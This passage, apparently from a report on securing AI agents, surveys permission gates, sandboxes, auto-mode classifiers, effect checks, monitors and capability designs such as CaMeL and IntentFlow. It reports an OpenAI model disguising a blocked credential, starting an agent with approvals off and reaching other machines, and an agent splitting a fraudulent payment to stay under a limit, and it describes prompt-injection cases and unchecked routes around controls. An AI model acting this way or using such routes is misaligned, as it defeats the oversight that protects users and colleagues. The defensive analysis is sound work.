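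Finding the cases afterward was also difficult. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, then widened the search to 481 million and found no others.

### An approved domain that had expired

A company that can't cut its agent off from the network may instead give it a list of approved destinations. Salesforce had such a list for Agentforce, its platform for building agents. In July 2025 the security company Noma told Salesforce about a way around the list. Noma called the method ForcedLeak, and The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity score as 9.4 out of 10.

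The attack began with a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that the instructions arrived through a web form that businesses use to collect inquiries from possible customers. When an employee later asked the agent about the inquiry, the agent could follow the hidden instructions and add a picture to its answer. The picture's web address would contain customer data, so loading the picture would send the data to whoever controlled that address.

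Salesforce's pages were supposed to load material only from approved domains. But one of those domains "had expired and become available for purchase", according to Noma, as quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. A criminal who bought it could have received the data without bypassing the check.

The check covered this route but wrongly approved the request, because the list contained only a name, and Salesforce had trusted the name's former owner. As with the remembered permissions that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about, the approval remained in place after the reason for it was gone.

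Salesforce began enforcing trusted addresses for Agentforce more strictly on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, and the case became public on 25 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* adds that the company also re-secured the expired domain. Both repairs limit where data can go. They would help less if an approved site let strangers post or collect material, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents built their relay there.

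### How auto mode sorts tool calls

Network rules don't help when the harmful action is inside the area where the agent is supposed to work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally handled this by asking the user to approve each command and file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that they had stopped reading them. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with an automatic gate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

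1. Tools that only read or search run without a check, as does anything the user's own rules allow. Auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules, such as permission to run any shell command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Anthropic's reasoning is that checking them would slow down routine coding, and that the user can review the changes through version control.
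3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it reconsiders with longer reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results so that neither the agent's arguments nor text on a malicious web page can persuade it to approve the action. After a block, the agent may look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

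Anthropic tells the classifier to judge a command by its actual effect, which is close to a check tied to the action. But whether the classifier makes that judgment depends on which tool the agent uses. It checks a shell command that deletes a record, but not an edit to a file in the project folder that deletes the same record.

#### The April 2026 stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested how much this matters. They wrote 128 requests for routine tasks: deleting old code branches, canceling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Many were vague. In one version, they wrote only that a stale job "could use attention". Each set of targets also included similar items that the user had no right to touch, such as a colleague's job. Fixed rules determined which items were off limits.

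Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on copies with imitation command-line tools. It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 93 of them (36.8%) were file edits that the classifier did not examine.

| Actions | Unsafe | Unsafe and allowed | Safe | Safe but blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits, not checked | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| Actions the classifier checked | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
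| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The 81.0% combines two different failures. Let *u* be the share of unsafe actions that never reach the classifier and *m* the share that it misses among those it checks. Then

overall miss rate = *u* + (1 − *u*)*m*

Here *u* is 51/142, or about 0.36, and *m* is 0.703, which gives an overall miss rate of 0.81. If the classifier had also checked the file edits and missed them at the same rate, the overall miss rate would have fallen only to 70.3%. So the classifier's errors on actions it checked caused more of the misses than incomplete coverage did. Coverage would matter more with a better classifier. If *m* were 0.17, the overall miss rate would still be about 47% because of the unchecked edits.

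The classifier's judgment is weak partly because Anthropic removes the results of tool calls from its input. Often only those results show whether a job belongs to the user or to a colleague. Anthropic knew about this drawback and accepted it to resist prompt injection.

The share of file edits depends heavily on how the researchers built the test. Their imitation systems kept records in files inside the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it sometimes edited those records instead. Ji and colleagues do not think it was trying to evade the gate. On a real cluster, editing a project file doesn't normally cancel a job. But if the project's files control a live system, as they do at companies that manage their servers through configuration files, an edit can change that system, and reviewing it later may be too late.

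The gate made little difference to how many tasks the agent completed safely, which rose from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8% in auto mode, or about four more tasks out of 128. The agent did best on restarting services, where the classifier stopped some unauthorized restarts in production but also blocked many that the user had authorized.

A model judged whether each action was safe, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. The researchers ran each request only once. They reported a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4% for the overall miss rate.

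#### Why Anthropic's figures are so much lower

Anthropic reports that the full classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. The first rate comes from 52 actions in real sessions where Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the second comes from 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict the 17%. Their requests deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, while most real work is less ambiguous. A false alarm is also much less likely when an agent runs a project's usual tests than when it restarts a production service. The 0.4% is how often auto mode interrupts normal work, while the 31.9% measures how it handles authorized actions that look risky.

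The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, or about nine misses, and the true rate for similar actions could reasonably be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected only cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterward, so the sample would leave out a colleague's job that disappeared without anyone noticing.

Neither figure predicts what will happen on another company's systems. The type of error in Anthropic's examples is more informative. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Ji and colleagues built their test around cases where the user's agreement is in doubt, so a high miss rate there is not very surprising.

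#### What has changed since April

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, as it had announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October it said it would extend the default to most other Claude apps on those plans.

Anthropic also gave the classifier more information: the state of the code repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the machine. The classifier is supposed to never approve sending secrets or code to an outside party, even if the user asks. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, found that the miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after a round of improvements.

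The strongest argument for auto mode is that people do the same job badly. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. People may be more careful with their own systems than in a paid study, but users now approve 97% of real requests, which suggests that many hardly read them. The dangers in the experiment were obvious and appeared as permission requests, so it did not test vague authorization or unchecked file edits, the two problems that Ji and colleagues found.

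The second problem appears to remain. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October study of approval systems for coding agents, ran Claude Code 2.1.288 and notes that file operations already allowed in the working folder still skip the classifier. Checking every edit would add delay and cost to the most common thing a coding agent does. A reasonable compromise might be to check only edits to files that control live systems, but somebody would have to identify those files in each project.

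The company Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. By late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that he said worked 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Anderson's 1972 doubt about testing applies here almost unchanged.

### Fifteen routes to one file

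Auto mode has to guess what the user wants, but Shobhan Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, had an explicit rule that Claude Code must not read certain files in his fluid simulation program. Those files contain unpublished or licensed methods, and anything the agent reads is sent to Anthropic's servers. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, still has to read them to build the program.

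*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) lists fifteen ways the contents of a protected file could reach the agent and compares them with two controls in Claude Code. The permission rules refuse tool calls that match certain commands or file paths. The sandbox stops shell commands, and any programs they start, from opening certain paths. The sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in file-reading tool, which follows the permission rules instead.

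| | Sandbox covers the route | Sandbox does not |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules cover the route | 2 | 1 |
| Permission rules do not | 7 | 5 |

The permission rules alone cover three of the fifteen routes, the sandbox alone covers nine, and together they cover ten. Both stop the agent from printing the file with a simple shell command. The one route that only the permission rules cover is the built-in reading tool. The seven that only the sandbox covers are variations on the shell command, such as reading the file through a link with another name. A rule that matches the text of a command misses these variations, but the sandbox detects when a program tries to open the protected path.

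The five routes that neither control covers are different, because each goes through something that the rules already permit:

- the compiler, which can print a file instead of compiling it
- a build script that reads the file as one of its steps
- the version control system, which keeps earlier copies
- an outside tool server that the agent can call
- a script that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points

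Roy considers the compiler the most important of these. Blocking it would protect the files and make the program impossible to build.

These counts come mostly from reasoning rather than measurement. Using decoy files, Roy saw Claude Code refuse two of the routes, and he inferred the rest from its documentation, its rules and how shells behave. He classified the routes by himself, for one configuration. Ten out of fifteen is therefore not the probability of stopping an agent, especially since each route represents a class of similar commands.

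He has better evidence on how hard it is to maintain a list of forbidden commands. Over five weeks his list grew from 14 rules to 586, and the number of commands it covered rose from 10 to 145, though it protected the same two paths throughout. The last revision added 30 rules but no new commands, because 15 commands blocked for the protected folder were still allowed for the protected file. Nobody had noticed this gap because each rule was correct by itself.

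The rules also blocked commands they did not forbid. Roy counted 64 refusals in seven weeks. In 54 of them, the agent had joined several commands together and only one broke a rule, but Claude Code refused the whole batch. Only four of the 64 refusals clearly concerned protected files, though his method may have undercounted these.

Other coding tools have similar gaps. Roy quotes GitHub's statement that its setting for hiding files from Copilot does not work in Copilot's command-line tool or agent mode. The company behind Cursor, the tool that PocketOS used, warns that its list of ignored files can't stop an agent from reaching those files through the terminal or outside tools. A user who hides a file in either product could easily think that the agent can't reach it.

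Moving the check closer to the file helps with some of these routes, but not with the compiler. On Linux, SELinux could let the compiler open the file but not the agent, though setting this up requires administrator rights over the machine, which Roy does not have. The harder problem is that the agent starts the compiler and reads its output, so it can use a compiler that has its own permissions to read the file. This is another case of the confused deputy. Limiting the compiler to the agent's permissions would prevent this, but the build would fail.

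Roy's alternative is to keep the files under a separate user account that runs the build and returns only the result. If the result contains the compiler's error messages, they will sometimes include protected lines. If it is only a pass or fail, the agent has no messages to help it correct its work, which is what Roy wanted an agent for. Roy has decided to let the error messages through. He has not closed the compiler route, but he now generates the rules from a single list of protected files to keep them consistent.

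## When two commands are the same action

Roy needed 586 rules for two paths because each rule described a command, and a great many commands can open the same file. Checking the action avoids this problem only if the designer can say what counts as the action. There are four obvious candidates:

- the text of the command
- the tool that the agent calls and the arguments it passes, such as a payment tool with an amount and a payee
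- the effect that the call turns out to have
- the outcome of a whole sequence of calls

The table applies each definition to four hard examples. "Yes" means a control using that definition has enough information to tell the harmful case from a harmless one, although it may still decide wrongly.

| Example | Text | Tool and arguments | Observed effect | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forbidden command written in another form | No | Only with a specialized tool | Yes | Yes |
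| A build command that deletes source code in one project but not in another | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An approved database update that also creates an unapproved notification | No | No | Yes, if the control observes the notification | Yes, on the same condition |
| Five payments of €900 under a limit of €1,000 | No | No | No | Yes |

### Commands, tools and arguments

Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that a rule matching the text of a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". It also says that patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. For example, a rule for downloads from GitHub that gives the address with "http" does not match the same address with "https".

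Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% could not fully block the operation they targeted, because other commands have the same effect. The lists are still useful because they cover the form of a command that an agent usually writes, which is probably the form it will use when it makes an honest mistake. They are much weaker against an agent that is refused and looks for another way to do the same thing.

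A specialized tool removes most of the variation in how a command can be written. If an agent can pay an invoice only by calling a payment tool with an invoice number, there is no wording to rephrase. But the call describes only what the agent requested, and running it may have other effects.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". Even if someone approves exactly that change and the agent uses the correct tool and arguments, things can still go wrong. The company may block the vendor after the approval but before the update. The database may have a trigger that automatically adds a notification whenever an invoice changes. If the agent is also sending the money, the payment service may accept the request but its reply may get lost, so the agent tries again and pays twice.

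A gate that checks tool calls also has to rely on what developers declare about their tools. Yu (2026) describes such a gate in *Metis* and states that the gate does not protect against tools with hidden side effects.

Zhang and colleagues built a system called EffectMatch to compare the approval with what actually happens. Before the update runs, the application writes down the set of approved changes, *A*. EffectMatch then runs the update inside a database transaction, which the database can still cancel, and collects the set of actual changes, *E*. For the invoice with the trigger:

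*A* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

*E* = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification}

EffectMatch makes the update permanent only if *E* = *A*, so here it cancels both changes. It also does not treat the update as a success if it cannot establish that *E* is complete. Each approval is good for one attempt, so a retry after a lost reply cannot reuse it. Later steps wait until someone has established what happened.

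In tests on 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch allowed every correct update and blocked every incorrect one that the researchers introduced. This excellent result depends on having *A*. An accounting application can list in advance everything that paying an invoice should change, but nobody can do that for a request such as "fix the failing tests", where most of the job is finding out what to change. Strict equality also rejects the notification even if nobody minds it.

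### Caper's trial run

*Shall We Approve?* proposes a system called Caper for coding agents, where no such list exists. The paper introduces it with an example in which a user asks an agent to remove the build files, which a computer can regenerate at any time, and compile the program again. The agent proposes the usual command, `make clean && make`. `make` looks up what "clean" means in the project's Makefile. In one project, "clean" deletes the build folder, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's saved history.

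The effect depends on both the command *c* and the state *s* of the project:

effect = *f*(*c*, *s*)

A check on the text uses only *c*, so it gives the same answer in both projects and is wrong in one of them. Making the check stricter only changes which one.

Caper runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off. It records the command's system calls and holds back the output, so the agent doesn't receive it yet.
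3. It condenses the record into a report of at most 8 kilobytes. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to other machines, output, and any reading of credentials. For small text files it includes the changed lines. It also states what it has left out.
4. A separate language model compares the report with the user's request and either allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent, so the command doesn't have to run again. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

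In one test, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, a command that also deletes three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approving model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which did what the user wanted.

#### The results

The researchers compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. One of them, SABER, has 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable-looking request the obvious way leaks a credential, destroys data or does some other specific harm. With Caper, 6.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems and 19.7% with no approval. The researchers calculated these rates after correcting errors in SABER's scoring. Caper also had the lowest rate under the original scoring, at 9.0% compared with at least 16.0%.

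In the other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, the harm is inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. Caper's rate was 7.8%, and the others ranged from 35.3% to 94.1%, with Claude Code's auto mode at 62.7%. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a harmless twin with the same request and command but a safe tool. Caper blocked the command in one of the twins (1.0%).

Those low rates could simply come from a good approving model, so the researchers also gave the same model less information:

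| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects instead of a prediction | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The prediction prevented slightly more harm than the observation did, but the approving model still blocked most of the harmless twins because a prediction left uncertainty. The trial run mainly made it possible to approve them. With a weaker approving model, the report cut the share of blocked twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, so the approving model must still judge a good report's contents well.

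Who judges the effects also matters. One of the six rival systems shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. The agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

Caper's trial run adds about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. The approving model typically takes another three seconds or so to decide, about as long as it takes without the report. Model fees are $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 without the report. These delays and fees are small for a coding agent. A more noticeable drawback is that the agent safely completed 48.6% of SABER tasks under Caper, compared with 57.4% with no approval, because it more often declined or stopped to ask.

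### Effects that leave the machine

Caper can restore only what is inside the container. It can't recall an email or a payment, so it keeps the network off during the trial. At PocketOS, a trial run would have shown that the agent's command tried to contact Railway, but not what the command deleted, because the deletion happened on Railway's servers. The approving model would have had to infer that from the command's text. If a company wants its agent to make payments, it has to let the request reach the network at some point, and Caper can't undo the payment after that.

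The trial also covers only one command at a time, and only once. A program could detect the sandbox and behave well there, or do its damage later. Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to defeat it.

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) deals with delayed harm by postponing the decision. In its example, an agent setting up a project follows an internet guide that includes installing a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so refusing them all would disrupt ordinary work. Kairos lets the agent install the hook in a temporary copy of the project and continue working. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key. Kairos refuses that request, and a judge, usually a language model, discards the hook based on this evidence.

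Kairos sits at the edge of the virtual machine that contains the agent. By the time an action reaches that edge, it is a file operation or a network request, whether it began as a tool call, a shell command or a script that the agent wrote. Kairos therefore comes close to defining an action by its effect alone. The one exception is that it treats the connection to the model's provider as part of the agent, so it would not have helped Roy, who wanted to keep his files from reaching Anthropic.

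On AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt injection tests, Kairos cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed as many harmless tasks as before. A stricter version without the judge refused everything that the written policy did not clearly permit. It stopped attacks about equally well but completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks, about half as many as the full system. The judge decides only the cases that the policy leaves open, because it also reads material from attackers, who can try to persuade it.

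Kairos can hold a network request if the agent doesn't need the reply to continue. If the agent does need the reply, as when it fetches a web page, Kairos has to decide before sending the request, using the evidence available by then.

### Five payments under the limit

Even a perfect description of each effect can miss a harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers without asking anyone, as long as no payment exceeds €1,000. A fraudulent invoice for €4,500 arrives. The agent finds that it can't pay the full amount, so it makes five payments of €900. The control checks each amount *a* against the same condition:

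*a* ≤ 1,000

All five payments pass, and the company loses €4,500. Each payment had the expected effect, so checking the effects one by one would not help.

The obvious repair is a running total. Let *S* be the sum of the payments that the agent has already made, and allow a new payment only if

*S* + *a* ≤ 1,000

The first payment passes because it brings the total from €0 to €900. The second would bring the total to €1,800, so the control holds it for human review.

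The company has to decide which payments belong in *S*. If it keeps a separate total for each payee, a fraudster can supply five account numbers. If the total restarts each day, the agent can pay on five different days. If it covers every payment in a month, three honest bills of €400 come to €1,200 and the third has to wait. The total also has to include payments whose replies got lost. The control must reserve each amount before sending it, because otherwise two simultaneous checks could both read *S* as zero.

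A control can calculate a sum, but some risky sequences of actions don't have one. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (2026), reading an internal document and sending an email are each safe, but an agent that reads a document containing credentials and then sends an email may have leaked them.

### Monitoring the whole run

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) argues that judging actions one at a time is no longer enough for models that work by themselves for hours, days or weeks. OpenAI had been using such a model internally, the same one that posted results to GitHub against its instructions. In OpenAI's main example, a scanner stopped the model from using a credential, so the model disguised it through steps that could each look acceptable.

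OpenAI suspended access and added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gives no figures, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier actions in the replays.

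"Low severity" fairly describes the outcomes of the misses, but it is less apt for what the model tried to do. The model started a second agent with approvals switched off, which the task did not require. It also logged in to other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to reach some that belonged to colleagues. In another case, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine where it was working, but the command timed out before it ran.

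OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks without a serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has been adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how well 16 language models time such interruptions. They built 1,139 simulated runs, each with a first visible sign of danger and a later point at which the harm would become irreversible. In one, the agent gets a notice that some files are critical, then decides to skip the confirmation and delete them in bulk. The model monitors each run step by step and succeeds only if it stops the agent between those two points and correctly names the type of danger.

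GPT-4o did best, at 40.74%, but it had written the first draft of the answer key, which may have raised its score. Most of the models were old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. On average, the models stopped 46.61% of the runs before there was any sign of danger, and only 0.44% too late. A company with such a monitor would mainly notice it interrupting work in which nothing had gone wrong yet, and might well respond by making it less sensitive.

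Sun and colleagues then replaced the alarming words in the runs with neutral ones. The leading commercial models could still anticipate danger, but the open-weight models lost most of their ability to do so, apparently because they had been reacting to the alarming words. A monitor meant to judge a whole sequence can therefore also end up filtering on wording.

This kind of monitoring is most necessary on long runs, which may also be the hardest to judge. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitoring models on sessions of up to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, a drop that their short-session results did not predict.

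### A rule about past events

Forge, a system from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, takes a different approach. Its user writes exact rules about what has already happened, and Forge checks them before each action. One rule deals with leaks of the kind described in *SafetyDrift*:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

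The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Forge blocks action *a* if *a* sends something to an outsider, untrusted material has influenced *a*, and *a* carries sensitive information. Two further lines define the second condition:

`Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).`

`Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').`

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on an earlier tainted event. Because the definition refers to itself, it covers chains of dependent events of any length. The rules for secrets have the same form.

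Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document that contains a prompt injection. The agent reads the document, then a confidential file, and then tries to email an outside address. Forge has recorded each event and the earlier events it depends on. The email depends on both the document and the file, so all three conditions hold, and Forge blocks it without needing to work out what the agent intended. If the agent had read only a public document, the same call to the email tool would have gone through.

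In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent sent out secret plans in all five trials when it had only a written instruction not to, and in none when Forge enforced the rule.

Forge can't detect which parts of a conversation influenced a model's next message, so it treats them all as influences. Once an agent has read something untrusted and something secret, the rule blocks every email to an outsider, even a thank-you note. Palumbo and colleagues tested a similarly strict policy on AgentDojo, which blocked important actions once untrusted material had entered the conversation. The attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.6%, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 83.7% to 33.2%. With a more detailed policy that checked whether the user had asked for the action and where its target came from, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of harmless tasks.

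Rules of this kind can also keep a running total. One policy for a coding agent counts the changed lines that no security scan has covered and blocks further edits once the total passes 1,000. A company could write its payment limit the same way, once it had decided which payments to count.

Even rules with exact logic depend on how someone defines their terms. A narrow definition of an action covers only one route to it, while a broad one requires judgment, which can be wrong. Forge has an example of each. In the narrow one, a policy forbids a coding agent to publish code with `git push` until security scans have covered every recent edit. The policy's logic accounts for the order of edits and scans, but it detects a push by searching the command for those two words. Anthropic's documentation warns that a rule of this type in Claude Code does not match a push written another way, and Forge's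 test appears to have the same gap.

The other policy concerns a personal assistant that may tell a manager when someone is free but not why they are busy. No list of words could cover every way of mentioning a medical appointment, so Forge uses a language model to check whether the reply gives a reason. In the demonstration, the model flagged a first draft that mentioned doctor's appointments and dinner with parents, and the assistant rewrote it with only the times. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the reply would breach privacy if the model missed a cleverly worded reason, and they have not measured how often that would happen when someone is trying to cause it.

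## Tying permission to the action

Forge's rule against leaks blocks many harmless emails because Forge can't determine what prompted them. The agent sends every email with its user's full permissions, whether the user or a stranger's web page prompted it. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, and they address the problem by tying each permission to a particular object and operation.

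### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The name comes from an accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story with some details changed. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in its own home directory, which also held the billing records. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the records.

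The operating system did check this request and correctly identified the program. But the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, so a customer without that permission only had to supply the file's name. Checking the customer's permissions instead would have protected the bills, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics. The compiler needed its own permission for the statistics file and the customer's permission for the file the customer named, and it had no way to specify which one to use.

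Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in the system directory, but some customers might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to the billing file specifically, but then someone would have to update the compiler for every other sensitive file. Tymshare let programs declare which of two authorities they were using, and soon found that some programs needed more than two.

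Hardy's solution is a capability, a credential that identifies an object and permits an operation on it. The compiler would hold a capability to write the statistics file. The customer would supply a capability for the debugging output instead of a file name. A customer who isn't allowed to write the billing file would have no such capability to supply. Railway's token, by contrast, could be limited to one environment but allowed every operation there.

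Hardy worked for a company that sold an operating system built on capabilities, so he was not neutral. He also warned that adding capabilities to an existing permission system sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Most of the designs for AI agents add capabilities to existing systems.

### Why an agent is easier to confuse

An agent that reads web pages and can send its user's email is a deputy in Hardy's sense. If it follows a page's hidden instruction to send an email, the mail server receives a valid credential and sends the message. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, recommends treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

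Hardy's compiler had separate code for the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could give each its own capability. A language model, however, processes the user's request and the web page together, and cannot reliably separate instructions from data. If it held several capabilities, an injected instruction could cause it to use the wrong one. The designs below therefore keep the permissions in ordinary software outside the model, which checks whether the user's permission covers each tool call the model proposes.

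*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives an example that shows how the designs differ. A user tells an agent, "Send the Q3 summary to my manager". The request contains no address, so the agent has to find one.

### CaMeL: where the address came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) tracks the origin of every value an agent uses. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

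1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it.
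5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

For the Q3 summary, a simplified plan might be:

```
thread = read_messages("general")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find my manager's address", thread)
send_email(address, summary)
```

Suppose someone has hidden an instruction in the thread to forward the whole mailbox. The quarantined model may follow it, but it can't add a step to a plan the privileged model already wrote. It can still return the attacker's address. The label shows that the address came from the thread, so a policy against untrusted recipients stops the email.

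The same policy also blocks the email even when the address is correct, because the label is the same. A company can avoid this by having the agent look up addresses in a directory that the policy trusts, but then a wrong entry in the directory passes the check.

CaMeL also checks a call only when the plan reaches it, possibly after a lot of work. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs, and gives the privileged model feedback on what to repair.

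How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends heavily on the model. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) cites CaMeL's headline result, a drop from 84% to 77% of tasks completed, and losses of 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 without a defense, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. Small models often can't write a program that runs, and the worst of them failed in 68% of cases.

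The privileged model must also be given the format of a tool's output before it receives any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks left this out and that the researchers had to add it. They considered this a small task that a company does once for each set of tools.

### IntentFlow: whether the user asked for that address

Checking where a value came from is a channel-tied control applied to values instead of requests. If the agent mistakenly picks the legal team's address from the company directory, the check passes because the source is trusted, and the summary goes to the wrong people. Ameur and colleagues call such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized". It can come from an outdated directory, an old email thread or a document an insider planted.

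Their system, IntentFlow, also compares the value with the user's request:

1. A language model turns the request into an "intent contract", which lists the action and its expected recipient, file or other target. A list of aliases, maintained by hand, turns "my manager" into an address.
2. When the agent proposes a tool call, IntentFlow picks out the arguments that carry authority, meaning those that determine whom or what the call reaches. In an email these are the recipient and the attachment. The subject and body are content, and the rules for them are looser.
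3. IntentFlow traces each value to its source.
4. It allows the call only if every argument *a* that carries authority, with its value *v*, passes two tests:

authorized(*v*, *a*) ∧ allowed source(*v*, *a*)

5. It computes a fingerprint of the approved call and compares it with the call that is about to run, much as a European payment code stops working if the payee changes.

The table compares three checks on the recipient of the Q3 summary.

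| Address the agent proposes | Source must be trusted | Address must appear in the request | IntentFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker's, from a web page | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The legal team's, from the company directory | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| The manager's, from the company directory | Allows | Refuses | Allows |

On 50 attacks that used trusted but unauthorized values, checking only the source of each value blocked none. IntentFlow blocked all 50 and allowed all 50 matching legitimate tasks. A "CaMeL-style" check, shown in the table's middle column, also blocked every attack. However, it requires every value to appear word for word in the request, so it rejected 16 of the 50 legitimate tasks that referred to a person or a server by an alias. Ameur and colleagues wrote this check themselves, without CaMeL's two models, so the 16 rejections are weak evidence about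 CaMeL itself.

The comparison with the request provided almost all the protection. Used alone, it let through 2 of the 50 attacks, both because the benchmark's contract mistakenly listed the attacker's server. In the main test of 200 attacks, IntentFlow let through 24, all of which altered content, such as the subject of an email. An attacker can still put a phishing link in a message to the right manager.

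These results are optimistic because the benchmark supplied correct contracts, identified the malicious documents and declared which arguments carried authority. A company would have to work these out itself. When IntentFlow had to infer the arguments' roles for tools from other developers, it missed 25.9% of those that carried authority, and the missed arguments skip the strict check. The alias list can also be wrong. If the user got a new manager and nobody updated the list, IntentFlow would approve the old manager's address.

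On a separate test of server addresses, IntentFlow stopped all 30 attacks but allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. Passing the unresolved cases to the user raised the number of legitimate requests allowed to 28, assuming the user always answers correctly, and still no attacks succeeded.

### DelegateGuard: permission that only shrinks

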